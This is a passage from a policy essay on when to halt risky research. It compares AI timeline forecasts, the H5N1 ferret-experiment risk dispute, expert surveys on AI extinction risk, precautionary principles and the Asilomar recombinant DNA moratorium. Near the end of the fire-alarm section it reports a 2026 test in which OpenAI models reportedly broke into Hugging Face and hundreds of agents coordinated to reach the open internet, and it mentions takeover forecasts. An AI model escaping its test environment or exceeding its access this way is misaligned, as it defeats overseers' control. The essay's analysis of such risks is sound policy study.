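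*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group moved to much shorter timelines in November, in response to METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

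The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same news differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

At the other extreme, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) expected it in 2047. Both dates are conditional on it arriving before 2100.

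The table assumes that the intervention time runs from the end of 2026 to the end of each forecast year. The six-month halt is also an assumption.

| Forecast | Years left | Ratio for an ordinary law (6.6 years) | Ratio for a halt that takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible AI takeover in 6 months (Christiano's earliest date) | 0.5 | 13 | 1 |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 1 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
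| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's even odds in August) | 2 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| General intelligence in 2047 (median superforecaster) | 21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| General intelligence in 2050 (median expert) | 24 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

AI looks like Field B on the short forecasts and more like Field A on the long ones. The dividing line is the middle of 2033, when a law started at the end of 2026 would come into effect if it took 6.6 years. Ordinary legislation on that schedule would be late whether the forecast is 2027 or 2029, but the much-discussed difference between those dates matters a great deal for whether emergency measures would also be late.

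The gap exists partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. The survey defines general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research years before it met that standard in law and accounting. The survey also predates METR's estimate.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to distrust the long forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, a forecaster who was wrong about those 18 months is not necessarily wrong about 2050.

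There is also evidence against the short forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that standard tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, he found that the length of task its AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular extrapolations implied. If he is right, the forecasts in the table's top rows are too early, but they would have to be off by more than five years for an ordinary law to arrive in time.

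Averaging the forecasts would be a mistake because it hides the risk that a law comes too late. Someone who gives equal weight to 2027 and 2050 has an average of 12.5 years left, which makes $\tau/T$ a comfortable 0.53. Yet that person also believes there is a 50% chance that an ordinary law would be more than five years late. A government should ask how likely $\tau$ is to exceed $T$, and how bad that would be, instead of dividing one best guess by another.

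### Deadlines in climate politics

Climate campaigners have already tested how the public responds to a countdown. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later. Newspapers reported the early end of this range as a 12-year deadline to avoid catastrophe, and parliaments and cities began to declare emergencies.

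Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, object that a deadline suggests disaster will strike suddenly when it passes, whereas most of the harm is likely to be gradual or intermittent. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists. They also think a deadline tempts politicians to extend it, either by letting temperatures overshoot the target for a while or by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet without cutting emissions.

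Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of their co-authors, makes a broader argument in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (Issues in Science and Technology). He says an emergency narrows policy to one number, the date of net zero, and pushes aside poverty, health and other concerns that have no deadline. He asks why antibiotic resistance or extreme inequality should not count as emergencies too. He also doubts that anybody could "undeclare" a climate emergency, because only meeting targets decades away would justify ending it.

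Sillmann and colleagues worry about what people might use an emergency to excuse. Some scientists had defended research on reflecting sunlight as a last resort in a climate emergency. They object that if a tipping point took everyone by surprise, governments would have to decide how much sunlight to reflect using the same models that had failed to predict it. They also argue, much as securitisation theorists do, that people declare emergencies rather than discover them. Lenton, a co-author, helped publish a formula for an emergency four years later. The two positions are partly compatible, since anyone using the formula must still choose which outcome to prevent and how much its damage matters.

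A professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison replied to Hulme in *Climate Emergency Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The professor accepts that declaring an emergency carries serious risks but thinks they are worth taking, mainly because the previous 30 years achieved so little. The professor thinks billions of people are unlikely to neglect everything except carbon for decades, because wars, recessions and epidemics always end up on the agenda. Power stations last for decades, so another 30 years of gradual policy could leave governments in 2050 resettling millions of refugees and deciding in a crisis how much sunlight to block, which would hardly be more democratic than declaring an emergency now. Lenton told Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risk.

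The reply deals well with delay but less well with the worry about credibility, which applies directly to AI now that prominent forecasters have named 2027. If that year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary, even though a forecast of "probably" allows for that result. The strength of the cliff edge objection depends more on the field. Warming does harm gradually, so a government that misses a target by a year has still gained something by trying. In Field B, the danger begins on a particular day, and a halt that starts a week after an irreversible step may achieve very little.

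## How much evidence an emergency claim needs

A government that acts on weak evidence may halt useful research needlessly, which will make people slower to believe its next warning. If it waits for strong evidence, it may not have any until the disaster happens. Careful calculation doesn't always help. In one dispute over flu research, the two sides used the same accident records, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

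### Two calculations about flu

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections have died. By 2012 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for in nature. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work.

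Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation:

1. American laboratories that handled dangerous agents recorded four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Simple models give a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would escape control and spread widely.
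3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
4. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion people. If between 1% and 60% of those infected died, the toll would be between 17 million and 1.6 billion. (The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion. The first figure looks like a slip, since both the inputs and the final result fit 17 million.)
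5. The expected toll is therefore between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

A month later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that average accident rates say little about a laboratory designed for this work. His own calculation runs as follows:

1. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so viral infections must be rarer than 1 in 70,000 worker-years.
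2. Airtight cabinets, long training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs cut the risk at least tenfold.
3. Vaccination prevents about 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt antiviral drugs prevent 80% of what is left. For the ten people with access to the Rotterdam laboratory, this makes an infection rarer than once in a million years.
4. The chance of passing the infection on starts at the same 5% to 60%. He divides it by 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by 100 again because a quarantined worker would meet at most one person instead of about 100, and by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets.
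5. An infection that spreads to anyone else should therefore occur far less than once in 33 billion years.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, a paper on the ethics of such experiments, quotes a summary that describes the 33 billion years as the expected time before a pandemic. Fouchier's claim was bolder, because he was estimating how long it would take for even one other person to catch the virus.

The factors in this table multiply to roughly 40 million, which is the gap between the two estimates per laboratory-year.

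| Why Fouchier's estimate is lower | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one viral infection, instead of four of any kind | 4 | Accident records |
| 10 people with access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
| Better equipment, training and procedures | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients |
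| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Number of people an adult normally meets |
| The virus spreads less well between people | 2 | Ferret experiments |

The factor of 10 and the two factors of 100 account for most of the gap. Without them, the estimates would still be about 400 times apart, but better accident data could narrow that remaining disagreement.

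Those three factors are also the weakest. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factor of 10 arbitrary and say no data support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They think vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They also say Fouchier counted some protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident records were already vaccinated or treated.

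Multiplying the safeguards' effects can also overestimate the protection they give, because they can fail together. Suppose that treatment and quarantine each cut the spread 100-fold when staff notice an infection and do nothing when they don't. If staff miss just 1 infection in 100, the two measures together reduce the spread about 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, because the missed infections account for almost all the risk. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless. Staff who believe that have no reason to quarantine a colleague who handled it.

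In an April 2015 reply to another critic, Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that no vaccine was readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not prevent deliberate theft.

The higher estimate has problems too. Its upper bound is 700 times its lower bound, and its death toll depends on a virus adapted to ferrets spreading through humanity like a natural pandemic strain. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge that this may overstate the danger, but they point out that if the ferret results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the experiments are also of little use for predicting pandemics. Fouchier's defence of the work's safety thus weakens the case for doing it, although he thinks scientists can still learn from ferrets how flu spreads through the air.

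Both sides had already taken a public position, and Fouchier's own research was at stake. The US government therefore hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of such research in the United States causing a pandemic by accident at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Even the lower figure is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's estimate for one laboratory, and too few laboratories do this work to explain the difference. Gryphon's range is still wide, with the upper figure 50 times the lower. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more research into how laboratory accidents happen.

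### When the calculation may be wrong

Fouchier's estimate is an example of a general problem with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion really means one in a billion if its argument is sound. The argument may rest on a bad theory, an unsuitable model or an arithmetical slip. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

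$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. And suppose that catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

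A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals receive, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole, but nobody's arguments are reliable enough to support a number that small.

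Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is almost zero, a flawed argument could have understated the risk by much more than it could have overstated it, because there is hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. The same reasoning would reduce an estimate close to 100%. If an argument gives a 90% chance of disaster, but has an even chance of being wrong and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is 47.5%.

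The formula is much better at exposing false confidence than at measuring danger, because its result depends on the risk that remains if the argument fails, which nobody knows. In the example, the figure of 1 in 1,000 for that risk was a guess. If the true figure were one in a billion, a flaw in the report would make no difference to the total risk. An opponent of an experiment could also pick a high figure and present the result as a calculation. The best remedy is usually a second, independent argument for safety. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion.

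Fouchier's estimate rises sharply once we allow for the chance that his argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is seriously wrong, and that if it is, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 a year, is right. The chance of a pandemic is then about 1 in a million a year. This is more than 30,000 times his estimate but only a hundredth of their lowest one, so rejecting his number doesn't require accepting theirs.

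### Counting false alarms

Most research fields will never threaten anyone, so any warning is less reliable than it seems. For example, if 1 field in 50 is dangerous, and a warning sign such as a public appeal by leading scientists appears in 90% of dangerous fields and 10% of safe ones, then only about 16% of the fields that show the sign are dangerous.

| | Dangerous fields | Safe fields | Share that are dangerous |
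|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 fields | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Fields with the warning sign | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Fields with a second, independent sign as well | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The sign is right 90% of the time, but only about 16% of the fields that show it are dangerous. Safe fields are so much more common that 98 of them show the sign, compared with 18 dangerous ones.

Whether 16% is enough depends on the response. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before people may ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Emergency rooms can accept so many false positives because keeping a healthy patient overnight for observation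 does little harm, whereas closing 98 harmless research fields would do a great deal of harm.

Suppose a dangerous field has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and a safe field has none. A field with the warning sign then has about a 1.6% chance. In the earlier example, a 200 billion dollar halt broke even at a 1% chance of catastrophe if it averted a fifth of the expected loss, and at 2% if it averted a tenth. Under the break-even rule, the warning sign would therefore justify the more effective halt but not the less effective one.

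An inquiry would usually be a better first step. Suppose it looks for a second sign that is as reliable as the first and independent of it. Fields that show both signs are dangerous 62% of the time, while those that show only the first are dangerous 2% of the time, the same as if nobody had raised an alarm. In Field B, the dangerous step is a year away and a halt takes three months to impose, so the government has time for one six-month inquiry but not two.

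This reasoning depends on the assumption that 1 field in 50 is dangerous. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same warning sign would be right less than 1% of the time. Two people can agree about how reliable a warning is and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how common dangerous fields are. History doesn't settle that disagreement, since a field that had caused human extinction would have left nobody to record it.

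### Asking AI researchers

For frontier AI, the most cited evidence on probability is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the newest, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers who answered gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median in 2023 was 5%.

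Respondents' estimates varied widely. Nearly half put the risk below 10%, and about a quarter put it at 25% or higher.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Worried people may have been more willing to answer, although busy or frightened people may have been less willing. If everyone who did not reply would have given an average of 5%, the overall mean would be about 6%. That is a third of the published figure, but it still amounts to 500 million expected deaths if all of it were extinction. The low response rate is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact number, but not to treat the risk as negligible. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

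The wording is a more serious problem, because extinction and permanent loss of power are different outcomes, and someone might think the second much more likely. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The survey's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, though the two events sound nearly the same. If people can't give consistent dates for something as familiar as jobs, their percentages for extinction are unlikely to be precise.

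Other surveys get alarming answers to broader questions. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or damage to democracy or privacy on a civilisational scale, so a very bad year of cybercrime might qualify. The study's method was still better than a simple poll, because the experts explained their reasoning to each other anonymously and revised their answers over three rounds.

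In a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by nine points even if the sample were random. A person could also reasonably call either a 2% chance or a 60% chance "plausible", so the answers can't be read as probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that over half the researchers in a survey, probably the same one, want frontier AI development slowed or stopped.

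Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate the probability (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). His figure matches the median in the AI Impacts survey by coincidence, because he was describing a worse outcome over a shorter period.

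Building AI systems doesn't make people good at forecasting what the systems will do to society, so these numbers are weak evidence for any particular probability. But they are fairly strong evidence against the claim that people who understand the technology consider the danger absurd. That matters because even a 0.1% risk would exceed every risk limit that regulators use in other industries.

### Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

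A government can have a case for emergency measures before experts agree on the danger, though officials often treat disagreement as a reason to wait. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and half at 0.1%, and the government cannot tell who is right. Its own estimate should be about 10%. Averaging probabilities is reasonable here, though averaging deadlines would not be, because the expected loss in the break-even rule is proportional to the probability. If emergency measures are worthwhile at 2%, the government has a case for acting even though half of its advisers think the danger is tiny.

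This reasoning gives a lot of influence to people with extreme views. If one expert in ten says that catastrophe is certain and the other nine say it is impossible, the average is also 10%. A government should therefore ask how the confident minority reached its view, rather than just averaging it with the others.

Price thinks the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who would set a catastrophic risk aside, because wrongly ignoring one does much more harm than wrongly taking one seriously. He wrote the article to criticise the journal *Nature* for dismissing talk of AI catastrophe as fearmongering, and he is mostly concerned with whether to investigate a danger. His view seems right about that. It is less obviously right about a compulsory halt, because a mistaken halt can also do serious damage.

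The better reason to wait is that more evidence is coming. In the flu dispute, the two sides disagreed about quantities that somebody could study, such as how often infections go unnoticed. A pause of a year or two while independent assessors examined them was a sensible compromise. Waiting makes sense only if someone can name the finding that would settle the matter, and if that finding would arrive in time to act on it.

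### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that decisive evidence about dangerous AI will not arrive in time. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where a student was filling in a form. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

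Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but it doesn't have this social effect. He expects no equivalent of the fire alarm for AI. He thinks people will always be able to find a reason why the latest advance doesn't count, and anyone who reacts early will look foolish.

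If an AI catastrophe would come without a clear warning, a government that waits for one will act too late. But this prediction can't show that the danger is real. If it is correct, there will be no clear warning whether AI is dangerous or safe, so the lack of one is not evidence for or against the danger. Believers in any imaginary danger could explain away the lack of a warning in the same way.

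Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives a reason to be suspicious of such dangers in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being as bad as it sounds, so there is about a 90% chance that they would become less worried if they could study it properly. Climate scientists can use models and evidence from the distant past to rule out many of the worst outcomes. People who study misaligned AI have to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may be very different from future ones, so their worry may persist only because nobody can check it.

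Suppose there are ten such threats, exactly one of which is real, and each starts with a 10% chance of being the real one. If researchers examine nine and find them all harmless, the tenth must be real. If they find the real one among the nine, the tenth is harmless, but anyone who hasn't heard the result will still give it 10%. An estimate that stays at 10% can therefore mean that people have looked hard and found a moderate danger, or that they have hardly been able to look.

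Garfinkel does not conclude that people should worry less about AI. Someone who thinks a clearer view of the danger would probably be reassuring can still be right to worry, because that view might instead be terrifying. A 10% chance that reflects ignorance counts as much in the break-even rule as one based on data. But that ignorance makes research into the danger unusually valuable, since even a modest study could change the estimate a lot.

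Garfinkel explains why an estimate may stay high without good evidence, and Yudkowsky explains why good evidence may come too late, so both can be right. They differ on the probability to start from. Garfinkel notices that very worried people sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if an even chance of disaster were the natural assumption. He starts from a low probability and wants arguments for raising it.

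Events in 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was partly too pessimistic about alarms. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek that September, describes how OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Within two months the head of Anthropic was publicly calling for slower development, and the article suggests that fear of AI catastrophe had entered the public mind. Although this made it more acceptable to be frightened, it didn't bring agreement on the probability of extinction, and an AI system that breaks into a company is still far from one that can't be stopped.

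### Precaution against precautions

The precautionary principle is a way to act without agreeing on probabilities. The weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Almost everyone can accept this, partly because it only rules out one bad excuse for inaction and leaves open what a government should do.

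Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's risk to human survival. They recognise that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope. Even if they are right, a state could meet this obligation through ordinary legislation, so their argument does not establish an emergency.

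A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any potentially harmful activity until its supporters have proved it safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on the activity's supporters. Taken literally, the strong version would ban nearly everything, because no proof of safety can reduce the chance of error to zero, as the flawed-argument calculation shows.

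Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions have risks too, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids them. Stopping flu experiments might leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic, and Fouchier notes that one has occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so nobody can prove that stopping is safe. Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

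He still supports some precaution. For catastrophic harms, he proposes that regulators pay special attention to the worst case and take steps against it even when they cannot reliably estimate its probability. But they should also consider what those steps cost and what new dangers they create.

This principle is much more usable, and it works best when only one of the choices could lead to catastrophe. The flu experiments are arguably such a case. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the money for making dangerous viruses could instead pay for safer flu research, surveillance or better vaccines. Any of these might produce unexpected benefits too. CDC experts did use mutations found in ferrets to judge which natural viruses were most threatening, but Lipsitch and Inglesby found no evidence that this had improved the experts' decisions. A halt would therefore have given up some knowledge of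 uncertain value to remove a small chance of killing millions.

Sunstein's principle is less helpful for AI, because both sides can describe a catastrophe. Supporters of a halt fear that a company will build something it can't control. Some opponents fear that a halt would let a more reckless developer take the lead and do the same. When the worst cases are equally bad, a government can't choose by comparing them and has to ask which is more likely.

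## How biology has decided when to halt research

Since 1974, biologists and their funders have halted several lines of research before anyone had shown that the work had harmed the public. The documents that announced these halts contain no numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, and many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object. Pollack feared that the new DNA would end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were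 safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

One scientist's restraint was enough while combining DNA was laborious, but by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had a much easier method that could join DNA from almost any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which then asked Berg to lead a committee.

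The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. making new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange) that could give bacteria toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have;
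2. joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They also advised care in joining DNA from animals to bacterial DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop.

Berg's committee based its concern on how *E. coli* exchanges genes rather than on any accident. The bacterium can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. The committee had few data and described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many years later, Berg told Katja Grace that the members had actually thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a history for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the interview.

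The letter set a loose condition for ending the halt. Near the start, it said the halt should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. By the end, it required only that they had made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the outstanding questions. In practice, the halt had an end because the committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

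The 11 signatories had the Academy's backing but no power over other laboratories. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request, yet everyone complied.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that nobody knew how likely the feared harms were, and proposed matching containment to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, staff would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would pass through airlocks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments would also need weakened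 bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

This meant the scientists did not have to agree whether an experiment had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a million chance of disaster. They only had to agree that it was riskier than another one. But such a ranking cannot show that even the strictest containment is strict enough, and they thought some experiments should still wait. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

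The participants voted on the statement by a show of hands on the last day. Someone counted about four votes against, but Fredrickson's account names five people who said they had objected, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The moratorium had lasted seven months.

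That June, NIH (1976) issued its own guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They prohibited some experiments and set conditions for the rest. For example, one class of weakened *E. coli* had to be so feeble that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains, but other federal agencies later required compliance too. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so the threat of losing a grant had most of the effect of a law.

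Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, describes a much less orderly process in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The voluntary agreement was losing its hold on scientists, and some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves, so he issued the guidelines before his staff had finished an environmental impact statement, knowing that opponents might accuse NIH of breaking the law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for three months anyway and then extended the ban to six. In May 1977 opponents filed one lawsuit to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to block a study that would have measured the risk. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the field, but none became law.

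Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and every proposed change attracted hearings, lawyers and environmental assessments. The relaxed version took effect in January 1979, 30 months after the original. It exempted many experiments and allowed for the rules to end eventually. Watson later recalled losing a couple of years of research, and most of that delay came after the moratorium had formally ended.

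### Whether the danger was overestimated

According to Berg and Singer, writing in 1995, the overwhelming view was that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. By then, researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and had found that species also exchange DNA in nature. "We overestimated the risks, but we had no data," Berg said later, in a remark quoted by Grace. He still thought caution had been sensible. Watson, who had signed the letter, came to see the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake.

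Scientists learned that recombinant DNA work was fairly safe mostly by doing it under restrictions. The workshop that pulled together the evidence on *E. coli* and its plasmids took place in June 1977, more than two years after the moratorium ended. These dates don't really support the common reply to critics such as Watson, which is that scientists learned this only because they had paused. The reply is a better defence of the containment rules than of the moratorium, which mainly allowed time to write the first version of those rules.

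Some of the reassurance may already have been available in 1974. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. Consulting experts in neighbouring fields therefore seems an easy first step for anyone considering a halt.

Fredrickson also argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of accidents since then, because the people there could not have known there would be none. This is the right way to judge the decision, but it leaves open whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, and there are reasons to doubt it. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had retested the method used to disable *E. coli* and found that the weakened bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary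 *E. coli* that had broken open.

Grace adds that the value of precautions depends on how severe an outbreak would be. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

The organisers also left weapons off the agenda, because they thought they had little useful to say about them. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer more dangerous pathogens. The conference dealt quite well with accidents in open laboratories, but the Soviet scientists engineering these pathogens were never going to follow its rules.

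### Pausing and restarting the flu experiments

The next big halt concerned the ferret experiments with H5N1 flu by Fouchier's team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would do no work likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with the viruses that already spread more easily among them.

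The researchers' reasons were very different from Berg's. They maintained that their laboratories were safe and their work valuable, and they wanted time to explain this to a frightened public. They gave no probability of harm and barely acknowledged any danger. The pause lasted much longer than planned, until January 2013, when the researchers said that those whose governments had approved the work had a duty to resume it. Those who depended on US funding had to wait for new funding rules, which appeared a month later.

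The US government began the next halt in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled live anthrax and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and someone had found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None involved an enhanced virus, but they made it hard to claim that the best laboratories did not have accidents.

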